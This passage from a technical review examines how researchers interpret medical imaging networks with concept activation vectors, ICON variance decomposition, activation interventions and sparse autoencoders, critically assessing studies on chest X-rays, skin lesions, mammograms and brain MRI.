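| 4 | Signs that doctors use to diagnose level 4 | High |
| 4 | A sign that doctors don't use for level 4 | Low |
| 1 | Microaneurysms, which doctors associate with level 1 | High |
| 1 | A category of aneurysms that doctors associate with level 2 | Relatively high |

The last row shows a disagreement between the network and the doctors. It matches an error in the network's grading, since the network often graded level 1 as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance at level 1.

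This explanation of the error is plausible, but the team didn't test it by reducing the network's response to the aneurysms and checking whether the grades improved. Agreement with doctors can also be misleading. One diagnostic concept was scars from laser treatment. Like chest drains, these scars show that somebody has already found and treated the disease. A network that relies on them could grade treated eyes correctly but do badly on untreated ones.

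Better evidence for TCAV comes from photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The team trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, then tested them on images without captions. If a network kept its accuracy, it must have relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the balance depended on how reliable the captions were. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

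### Concepts that come in degrees

Some clinical properties are measurements, such as the average size of cell nuclei in a tissue sample. To build an ordinary CAV for nucleus size, a researcher would have to divide the samples into "large" and "small" at an arbitrary cutoff. To avoid this, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller introduced regression concept vectors in 2018 in work on tissue images.

Here the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts measured nuclear size from the activations. Its weight vector points in the direction of fastest increase in predicted size, and the directional derivative of the tumour score along that vector shows whether larger nuclei raise or lower the score. The vector is meaningful only if the regression predicts nuclear size well on new samples.

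Regression vectors and ordinary CAVs have no common scale. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) therefore left both out of a brain-scan study whose concepts included yes/no properties, such as a history of anxiety, as well as measurements, such as blood pressure.

### Why the scores vary between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the result depends on which random images a researcher draws. They proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models agreed with this.

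By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling at some point or hardly fell at all in most of their experiments. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. Even a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity, which changes whether the image counts as 0 or 1 in the score. They warn that one run could give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5.

The problem is particularly bad in the last layer of a chest X-ray network like CheXNet. The gradient of a finding's score there is the same weight vector $w$ for every X-ray, so the sensitivity $w\cdot v$ is also the same. It is therefore positive for all the images or for none, and a single run can only give 0 or 1. If the concept has no effect on the score, the two results are equally likely.

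Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. Researchers who need a stable direction, for example to change activations along it, should instead compute one CAV from all the images, using the difference between the mean activations of the concept images and the random images. This is much faster than fitting a classifier.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to divide the images. They use all of them for a single CAV and replace each hard vote with a smooth one:

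$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity for image $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of $S_i$ across repeated estimates of the CAV, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\kappa = 1$, sensitivities of 3, 0.2 and −0.2 standard deviations count as 0.999, 0.58 and 0.42, whereas hard voting would count them as 1, 1 and 0. Under their assumptions, each of these values is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ separate runs, and its variance is no larger.

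Their formulas show how much this helps for a concept with no effect at all. These are the variances of the score for one image, with five runs for the averaged version:

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| One hard vote | 0.250 |
| Hard votes averaged over five runs | 0.050 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.032 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.083 |

Smoothing removes much of the variance, but none of the four values falls as the number of images grows. Both smooth votes divide the sensitivity by its uncertainty, and both quantities shrink at the same rate. With $\kappa = 1$, a neutral concept's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, much like a p-value when there is no effect, so a single score of 0.9 is weak evidence that a concept matters.

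Tests on bird photographs supported the theory. Smoothing lowered the variance and barely changed the ranking of the concepts. The choice of example images had a larger effect. When Schnoor and colleagues estimated each concept's direction within each species and averaged the results, the scores could differ considerably from those based on all the images pooled. A pooled direction may partly represent the species in which the concept is common. Similarly, a CAV for chest drains may partly point towards pneumothorax, and averaging or smoothing would not correct this.

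Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that CAVs for the same concept can also point in quite different directions depending on the dataset, and that they can depend on where the concept appears in the image. For example, if most example images show the drain on the left, the CAV may not fit a drain on the right.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Probes and CAVs analyze one concept at a time, which is why correlated concepts are such a problem. Rane and colleagues propose a method called ICON ("independent canonical concepts") that analyzes all the labeled concepts and the diagnosis together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the diagnosis and an unexplained share.

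The first step is partial least squares, a standard statistical method. It looks for a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of units that vary together as strongly as possible across the images. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next, until a new pair would add less than 1%. The second step divides the explained variance of each pair among the concepts. They enter a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and each gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. The share of concept $c_k$ is

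$$\text{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2\,\Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

where $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the variance in the $i$-th combination of units that $c_k$ adds when its turn comes, $\lVert\gamma_i\rVert^2$ converts this into variance of the whole layer, and $\text{Var}(H)$ is the layer's total variance. All the shares, including the unexplained one, add up to 1.

Suppose the melanoma label explains half the variance of a combination of units, and an image artifact has no effect of its own but correlates with melanoma at 0.8. Tested alone, the artifact would seem to explain 0.5 × 0.8², or 32%, of the variance. ICON enters melanoma first, so it attributes the full 50% to melanoma and none to the artifact.

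This rule prevents false alarms but can hide real effects. If the combination is 0.55 times melanoma plus 0.45 times the artifact, with the same correlation, the two matter almost equally. But melanoma still enters first and gets 92% of the explained variance, leaving 8% for the artifact. A low ICON share is therefore more reassuring when the concept and the diagnosis are only weakly correlated in the test images.

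### A microscope ring in the melanoma images

Skin images often contain rulers, plasters or pen marks, and networks can learn to use these as shortcuts to a diagnosis. To control the strength of such a shortcut, Rane and colleagues removed the 795 images in the ISIC 2019 dataset that already showed a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens into some of the remaining images. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. All ten used the same architecture and a class-weighted cross-entropy loss.

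The networks were all examined on the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas showed the microscope lens. ICON measured how much the lens contributed to the variance in the final scores that the listed concepts and diagnoses together explain. The lens's share of this explained variance rose from about 0 for the network trained without it to 43% for the network trained with it in 90% of the melanomas. For the network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanomas, 42% of the total variance was unexplained. If the unexplained part was similar for the 90% network, the lens accounted for about a quarter of all the variance in that network's scores.

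Two further tests looked for false alarms in the last two layers. One examined the network that had never seen the microscope, on test images where the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The other examined the network at the 40% level for a timestamp that no training image contained, while the timestamp's correlation with the microscope rose from 0.32 to 0.95. The shares should have been zero in both:

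| Method | Microscope, network trained without it | Timestamp, absent from all training images |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Linear probe | Up to 12% | Rose with the correlation |
| Original TCAV | High and unsteady | 0.5% to 11% |
| TCAV with difference of means | High and unsteady | About 9% |

The 12% is a larger error than it may seem, because the team divided each score by the sum over all eighteen concepts and diagnoses. Equal scores would give each one 5.6%. Even a perfect score of 1 for the microscope would come to only 12% if the other seventeen scores added up to 7.3. As in the drain example, the probe picked up the microscope through a correlation. The network encoded melanoma, and most melanomas in these test images came with a microscope lens.

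The correct answer of zero is a reasonable assumption. A network that has never seen a microscope lens may still respond to its dark rim, for instance because the rim resembles something else in the training images. The team could have checked this by comparing the clean network's scores with and without the lens.

The first test also examined all ten networks where the correlation between microscope and melanoma was only 0.30. Under a stronger correlation, ICON could have attributed much of the microscope's share to the melanoma label, even in a network that relied on the microscope. For the same reason, ICON could understate the importance of drains in a hospital archive where most pneumothorax images show one.

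### Simulated brains with known answers

To compare the methods where the correct shares are known, Rane and colleagues generated simple artificial brain images and trained 90 small networks on them. Only 15 of the 100 candidate concepts affected the images. They measured the error as half the sum of absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so an error of 0.34 means that 34% of the total importance went to the wrong concepts.

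| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON did better in the hidden layers, although an error of 0.34 is still substantial. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the team defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. The team acknowledges that part of the error for probes and CAVs arises because they measure something else.

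In this simulation, thirteen concepts were visible in the images but irrelevant to the prediction. Together they made up 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the output, 32% to 46% one layer before it, and only 1% to 2% in the output itself. A network can therefore encode a lot that it doesn't use, even close to the output. Extra concept detectors in the last convolutional layer of a chest X-ray network could also encode information that the network doesn't use.

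ICON also measures variance in the activations, so a concept that accounts for a large share of the variance in a hidden layer is strongly encoded there. To judge whether the network uses the concept, Rane and colleagues recommend following its share through the layers. In the skin networks, the microscope appeared in the early layers with or without the shortcut, but it persisted through to the output only in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

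### Two brain-scan models

The team then applied ICON to two networks trained on brain MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They labeled the scans with 30 concepts, such as sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

The first network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge drink with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the ICON analysis, sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and the drinking label explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. A linear probe also gave high scores to drinking and to health-related concepts such as body mass index, which made it harder to tell what the network relied on. When the team trained a new network on data with equal proportions of men and women in both groups, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

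This supports the explanation based on sex, although the retrained network kept a third of the accuracy above chance. Its lower accuracy shows that this architecture can learn little from the data besides sex. This is strong but indirect evidence of what the first network used, because the retrained network is a different one.

The second network estimated a person's age with a mean error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to true age, less than 1% to the other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because retired people are older. To check these rankings, the team tested whether the network's output still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other leading candidates:

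| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | < 0.001 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.44 |
| Position of the scanner table | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.48 |

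The three significant concepts are the three that ICON ranked highest after age, which the team takes as support for even very small ICON shares. The match is less clear-cut than it sounds, because blood pressure narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.00625 and several ICON shares are the same to three decimal places. The evidence against employment status, the probe's top-ranked concept, is stronger, because the output didn't depend significantly on it once age was known. For six of the eight concepts, the team could also build a test set where the concept no longer correlated with age, and the network's error didn't change significantly on any of these sets.

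ICON can't find a concept that nobody has labeled, and it assumes that concepts are encoded linearly. The unexplained share therefore includes both concepts missing from the list and concepts encoded in a more complicated way. In the hidden layers of the skin networks, this share was about 80% or more, so the listed concepts described only a small part of what those layers contained.

### Changing a concept and watching the output

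All these methods examine a network without changing anything. In an intervention, researchers change the concept and measure how the output changes. The team in the skin experiment could do this with the images themselves, because they had inserted the lens and still had the originals. The network trained with the lens in 90% of the melanomas lost 7.0 percentage points of balanced accuracy when tested on images without it. The loss was about 1.3 points for the network trained at the 40% level and 0.2 points for the one at 10%. These losses are direct evidence that the networks used the lens, and they show how much accuracy depended on it.

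Nobody can remove a chest drain from an X-ray so cleanly, so researchers may have to change the activations instead. If $v$ is the drain direction, with length 1, and $\bar m$ is the average of $v\cdot a$ over images without a drain, the change

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a - \bar m)\,v$$

gives every image the same, drain-free value along that direction and leaves the rest of the activations alone. Steering adds a chosen amount of $v$ instead, to see whether the pneumothorax score rises as the simulated drain signal gets stronger. In the retinopathy network, a researcher could reduce the activations along the direction for level 2 aneurysms and check whether fewer level 1 images came out as level 2.

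A concept can be readable from a model's representation without affecting its predictions. Rane and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which removing a readable property from the representation often left the predictions unchanged.

The results of intervening on a direction still depend on how well the direction isolates the concept. The same review describes a study of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appeared almost only on men. Their CAVs were so similar that steering an image generator towards neckties also added moustaches. Similarly, if a drain direction partly represents pneumothorax, removing it would lower the pneumothorax score even in a network that did not use drains. Estimating the direction only from images with a pneumothorax, half of them with a drain, would reduce this risk.

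Removing a concept can also mislead when it has no effect, because the network may also encode the concept in other directions, or nonlinearly, and still use it. Large changes can produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to these may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

### What this means for comparing two losses

A concept can be easier to read out of one network but matter more to another network's predictions. In a hypothetical example, one network is trained with BCE and another with weighted BCE, and each has a final layer that turns the activations directly into a pneumothorax score. In both networks, the activations along the drain direction have a standard deviation of 1 among images with a drain and also among images without one.

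| | BCE | Weighted BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between images with and without a drain | 1 | 3 |
| AUROC of a probe for drains | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Weight of the drain direction in the pneumothorax score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| TCAV score for drains | 1 | 1 |
| Mean change in the score when the drain signal is removed | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Judging by the probes, the weighted network has learned much more about drains, but removing the drain signal changes its score only a third as much as the other network's. TCAV can't distinguish the two networks, because the weight is positive in both. The same could happen with consolidation or any other sign of disease, so an imbalance loss that makes pathology easier to read out doesn't necessarily make the predictions rely on it more.

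The sensitivities themselves, 0.9 and 0.1, depend on the scale of the activations, so comparing them directly can mislead. Doubling all of a network's activations and halving its final-layer weights would halve the sensitivities without changing any output or the effect of removing the concept.

The effect of removing drains on the score can be compared between BCE and weighted BCE, because in the ideal case the weighting only adds a constant to every score. The focal loss also compresses the scores. With the settings from the NIH comparison, true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50 are 4.6 apart in log-odds under BCE, but the ideal focal outputs of 0.11 and 0.40 are only 1.7 apart. Removing drains would therefore change the focal network's score much less than the BCE network's, even if both relied on drains to the same extent.

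Comparing rankings avoids this problem. A researcher could remove the drain direction from each network and compare the AUROC before and after, separately for pneumothoraces with and without a drain. If a network relies on drains, its AUROC should fall mainly for patients who have one. Both networks should also be at a similar stage of training, because their use of concepts can change as they learn. For example, in the brain-age network, the patient's position in the scanner dominated the small explained share early in training, and age dominated it later.

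## Mammograms and radiographs: finding concepts that nobody named in advance

Concept detectors, linear probes and concept activation vectors all start from a list of labeled concepts, so they can't find concepts that aren't on it. For example, a chest X-ray network might respond to how the patient was positioned, but these methods would miss that if nobody had labeled positioning.

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, add that such a list reflects what researchers already expect to find, so they search the activations instead. They put a layer's averaged activations for many images into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. They then rank the directions by their effect on the output, measured as activation times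 gradient. A direction can still mix concepts. One for police vans responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws, and clustering its top images split it into a police logo and dog fur. In a workshop version of the method, *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to find the odd one out among five image segments, and the participants succeeded 88% of the time. These image tests used everyday photographs. The method also starts with at most as many directions as the layer has units, and a network may encode more concepts than that.

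### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network can encode more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations $x$ of the first, whose weights stay fixed:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

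The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, called features, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the features. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations so that most are zero for any given image. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations (TopK), or an average of $k$ per image across a batch (BatchTopK). A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct $x$ from the first part of its feature list alone, which encourages general features to come first.

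Suppose a layer has two units but encodes three concepts: a drain in the direction (1, 0), the edge of a collapsed lung in (−0.6, 0.8), and consolidation in (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no constants and $\lambda = 0.1$.

A patch of an X-ray that shows only the lung edge, at strength 2, has activations (−1.2, 1.6). Its dot products with the three directions are −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which equals the input, so the loss is only the penalty of 0.2. The SAE has isolated the lung edge, although neither of the two units responds only to the lung edge.

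If the patch also contains a drain at strength 1, the activations become (−0.2, 1.6) and the features are 0, 1.4 and 0. The drain is missing from the features, and the loss rises to 0.78. Further training could fix this in two ways. Separate features for the drain and the lung edge, with strengths of 1 and 2, would reconstruct the patch with a penalty of 0.30. A single feature pointing along (−0.2, 1.6) would reduce the penalty to 0.16. If drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together, the loss therefore favours one feature for the combination. An SAE needs no concept labels, but it can still merge concepts that are correlated in the images.

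Researchers name a feature from the images that activate it most, much as experts name units, but they often use a language model to choose the name. They can test the name by using it to predict which other images activate the feature.

### Mass and calcification in mammograms

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) applied an SAE to Mammo-CLIP, a network trained to match mammograms with radiology reports. Nakka looked at two concepts, masses and suspicious calcifications (specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer), in about 20,000 images from 5,000 patients, and compared two versions of the network. In the pretrained version, only a new final layer was trained to predict the concept, while in the fine-tuned version the whole network was.

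The SAE encodes the 2,048 activations at each position in the last layer's grid as 16,384 features. Feeding the reconstructions to the classifier instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by less than 2%.

Nakka selected features for a concept by averaging each feature's activation over all positions in all images that show the concept, then keeping the ten features with the highest averages. This rule favours features that are active over large areas. A calcification feature with activation 5 in 1% of positions averages 0.05, while a background feature with activation 0.5 in half of all positions averages 0.25. The background feature would rank higher even if it were just as active in images without calcifications. Ranking features by the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept would avoid this.

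Nakka then compared the features with the annotated regions, by drawing boxes around the most active 5% of positions and counting a box as correct if its IoU with an annotated region reached 0.25. The resulting score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. In this table, the last column is the mean of the ten published scores:

| Concept | Network | AUROC with SAE | Best feature | Mean of ten |
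|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | Pretrained | 0.933 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.278 | 0.107 |
| Mass | Pretrained | 0.763 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0.855 | 0.316 | 0.168 |

Nakka describes the match as good for calcification and weak for mass. In the example heatmaps, seven of the ten calcification features were strongly active inside the annotated region. But the match seems better for mass when judged by the scores, since four mass features scored about 0.29 to 0.32 and only two calcification features scored above 0.25. This may be partly because the scoring method gives small findings low scores. If the most active 5% of positions form a single box, its IoU with a region that covers 1% of the image can't exceed 0.2.

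Two interventions tested whether the classifier uses the selected features. Keeping only the top features for images with and without the concept, and setting all others to zero, nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases with as few as ten features per group. Setting the top features to zero instead sharply lowered AUROC once more than ten were removed. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a small set of features. But both interventions changed whole groups that mixed features for pathology with features for background, so they don't show which features mattered. Nakka also doesn't report a comparison with removing other, equally active features, which might lower AUROC by a similar amount.

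The main confounder was feature 15699, which responds to a background region and was strongly active in both networks, with or without calcifications. Nakka's interpretation that the classifier partly relies on background doesn't follow from these activations alone. If the classifier averages over positions before a linear final layer, as CheXNet does, a feature with the same average in every image shifts all scores equally and can't affect AUROC. Variation in that average between images could affect it, and setting the feature to zero would show how much.

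Fine-tuning increased the difference between the average features of images with and without calcifications. Feature 13867, which scored 0.256 for location, became the dominant signal for calcification. This fits the higher AUROC, but the comparison favours the fine-tuned calcification network, because Nakka trained a single SAE on it and reused that SAE for the other networks. The SAE's features may suit that network best. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the fine-tuned mass network also scored far better than the pretrained one, even though the SAE hadn't been trained on it.

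A later mammography study, *Mammo-FM* (2025), ranks the features of its SAE by Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the predicted cancer risk. This selection rule is better because a background feature that is always active but doesn't affect the prediction would rank low.

### Automatic names for chest X-ray features

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a network that matches chest X-rays with reports. The SAE represents each image's 512 activations with 8,192 features, about 16 of which are active at a time. The reconstructions explained 98% of the variance, but 30% of the features never became active.

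The team first correlated each feature with the CheXpert labels and used entropy to measure how evenly the correlations were spread across them. The mean entropy was 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 for the original units. An even spread over $n$ labels has an entropy of $\log_2 n$, so these values correspond to even spreads over about 4.8 and 5.2 labels. By this measure, the SAE features were only slightly more specific.

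Then they had MedGemma, a medical model that processes images and text, name the features. For each feature, it received 15 of the most activating images and 15 from the middle of the activation range, and described what they shared. To test a name, the team gave it to MedGemma with 30 images that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and asked which images matched the name. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

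The best name, which combined severe pulmonary edema with air trapped in the lungs and under the skin, reached 82%. In total, 21 distinct names reached about 70% or more, compared with two for the original units, but there were far more SAE features to choose from. If the team tested all of the roughly 5,700 active features, 21 is 0.4% of them, the same share as two out of 512. The list leaves out duplicate names, and the team's density curves show a larger share of SAE features at high accuracies, so the true gain may be between none and tenfold. With 5,700 features and 60 images per test, random guessing would also bring about eight names to 70%. The team ran a control with shuffled names, which lowered the accuracies overall, but didn't report how many shuffled names passed 70%.

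A name with an accuracy of 73% may still be correct. For example, effusion, or fluid around the lung, is common in hospital X-rays, so many images that don't activate an effusion feature will still match the name "effusion". Four of the 21 names describe right-sided effusions, which suggests that the features differ in ways the names don't capture. Another name combines a right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and several tubes. Its feature may be merged, like the one in the worked example, or MedGemma may have listed everything it found in the images.

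The share of well-named features was also small in MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) tested names for nearly all of 16,384 features. Only 288 (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing. One of the best, at 0.96, was a feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes. SAEs are meant to find concepts like this one, which nobody had listed in advance. But the feature may respond partly to words about tubes. MAIRA-2 also processes text, and the researchers gave the naming model only text because they doubted it could read X-rays. Adding features to the activations to steer the reports had mixed success.

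### An untrained network as a control

A good reconstruction can look like evidence that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested this with a network that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the activations of BiomedParse, a medical image network, DINOv3, a general-purpose one, and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The data were 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. Each network got 32 SAEs with different sizes and sparsity settings. $R^2$ is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and AUROC measures how well the sparse features predict anatomical labels:

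| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUROC, original activations | 0.907 | 0.912 | not reported |
| AUROC, sparse features | up to 0.82 | up to 0.85 | 0.606–0.651 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

An SAE reconstructed the untrained network's activations with an $R^2$ of up to 0.915, higher than any value for DINOv3, but the features were of little use for recognizing anatomy. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that the activations are easy to compress, which can be true even when they carry little clinical information. The same caution applies to the 98% reported for MedSAE.

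Ten BiomedParse features gave an AUROC of about 0.80, or 87.8% of the original. But random guessing gives 0.5, which is already 55% of the original. The ten features therefore recovered 73% of the original's margin over guessing.

Monosemanticity is meant to measure whether a feature responds to one thing. The score is high if the ten images that most activate a feature contain the same few organs. Wesp and colleagues write that the untrained network scores well below both trained ones, but its range of scores overlaps with BiomedParse's. A high score could also be misleading, because the ten images could be neighbouring slices from one patient. A scan has almost 500 slices on average, and neighbouring ones would contain the same organs whatever the feature responds to.

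For the naming test, MedGemma described the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores in each trained network. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images and picked the right description out of five for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features; guessing would get about 20 right. This test is easier than the one in *MedSAE*, because the correct description only has to fit the images better than descriptions of other features do, and those might concern a different body part. The team defend using MedGemma to both write and judge the descriptions by saying that the two runs were independent and used different prompts, but a mistake that MedGemma makes consistently could still go undetected.

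The team didn't name the untrained network's features, so we don't know how many would have passed. The dataset also excluded pathological cases, so we can't tell from this study whether SAEs separate diseases as well as they separate anatomy and scan types.

### Rare features and random seeds

The reverse control keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran it on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or forced the decoder's directions to stay close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on targeted edits of the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). So names that pass an automatic test are weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions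 the network uses.

Their experiment with artificial data matters more for rare diseases. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common.

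An SAE's reconstruction loss counts every input equally, as BCE does, so a rarely active feature contributes little to the total. Hernias appear in 0.2% of the NIH images. If a hernia fills 2 of the 49 cells in the last grid, it appears in 0.008% of positions. An SAE could easily miss such a feature even if the network encodes it well. A comparison of losses that relied on SAEs might therefore overlook the rare findings that imbalance losses are supposed to help with.

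SAEs also vary between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of a language model, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the type used in *Mammo-SAE* and *MedSAE*, were more stable than TopK SAEs. The shared percentage depends on the set-up and on what counts as a match, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes most of the features in its data as stable.

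Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and removing a single unstable feature had little effect. Groups of unstable features often covered the same small set of dimensions in every run, but each SAE divided these dimensions differently. These results are reassuring for conclusions about what a network encodes overall, but feature counts could still change from run to run.

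All three objections come from work on language models, and medical studies have done little to test them. Expert review of the names is also rare. Neither *MedSAE* nor the CT and MRI study included it, though both teams say it is still needed.

### Comparing two networks feature by feature

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) used SAEs to compare networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. They trained a U-Net (a convolutional network) and a SegFormer (a transformer) on the same scans of adult patients, then trained a separate SAE on a middle layer of each. An automatic procedure labelled the features by where they were active, and the researchers added up the activation for each feature type over 100 cases. Tumour features accounted for 2.8% of the activation in the U-Net and 28.8% in the SegFormer.

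Such a large gap looks like the effect Khakzar and colleagues claimed for imbalance losses, in which networks with equal scores learn different features. But the study reporting the gap doesn't give the two networks' segmentation scores alongside it, so their scores may differ too. The choice of layer could also explain part of the gap. The same study found that SegFormer's features become more focused on tumours from early to late layers, and the middle of a U-Net may correspond to an earlier stage of processing.

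A smaller share of tumour features isn't necessarily worse, either. When the team amplified the most active features in the 60 adult cases with the worst results, the mean Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, rose from 25% to 43%. Most of the features responsible were background features, which a count of pathology features would leave out, and amplifying them suppressed false tumour predictions.

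The team also compared SegFormers trained on different groups of patients, by matching their features:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other, separately for the encoder and decoder weights.
2. For each set of weights, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.8.

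Networks for adults and children shared 58.9% of their features, and networks for adult tumours and healthy brains shared 36.1%. Changing the unshared features affected the segmentations more than changing the shared ones. For example, when the network trained on adults segmented children's scans, suppressing its features for edema (swelling around the tumour) raised the Dice score for edema from 39.4% to 74.2%. The team tried many strengths for these changes and judged them against the true outlines, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. They suggest using the model's uncertainty to choose the strength instead.

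No one seems to have used SAEs to compare imbalance losses yet. *Med-SegLens* could serve as a template, with a few changes. It matches features by comparing weights unit by unit, so two networks with different random starting weights could encode identical concepts and still share almost no features by this measure. A comparison of BCE and weighted BCE should start both networks from the same pretrained weights, or match features by the images that activate them.

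The comparison also needs a baseline for how much networks differ by chance, which the team don't report. If two networks trained with BCE shared 60% of their features, and a BCE network shared 58% with one trained with weighted BCE, the loss would have made little difference. If the second figure were 35%, it would be worth naming the unshared features and removing them to see whether AUROC falls. Training a single SAE on equal numbers of activations from both networks would avoid the need to match features, and neither network would have the advantage that the fine-tuned one had in *Mammo-SAE*.

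Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) have already done something close to the BCE half of this comparison. In *CXR-LanIC*, they extracted about 5,000 patterns from a chest X-ray classifier trained with BCE, including 1,500 for the lungs, 600 for the space around them and 400 for medical devices. They had not yet named the patterns or had radiologists check the explanations, but planned to do both. The classifier used only images, but the team also used radiology reports to extract the patterns, so some patterns may reflect the reports' wording. A comparison of losses would have to extract patterns without the reports.
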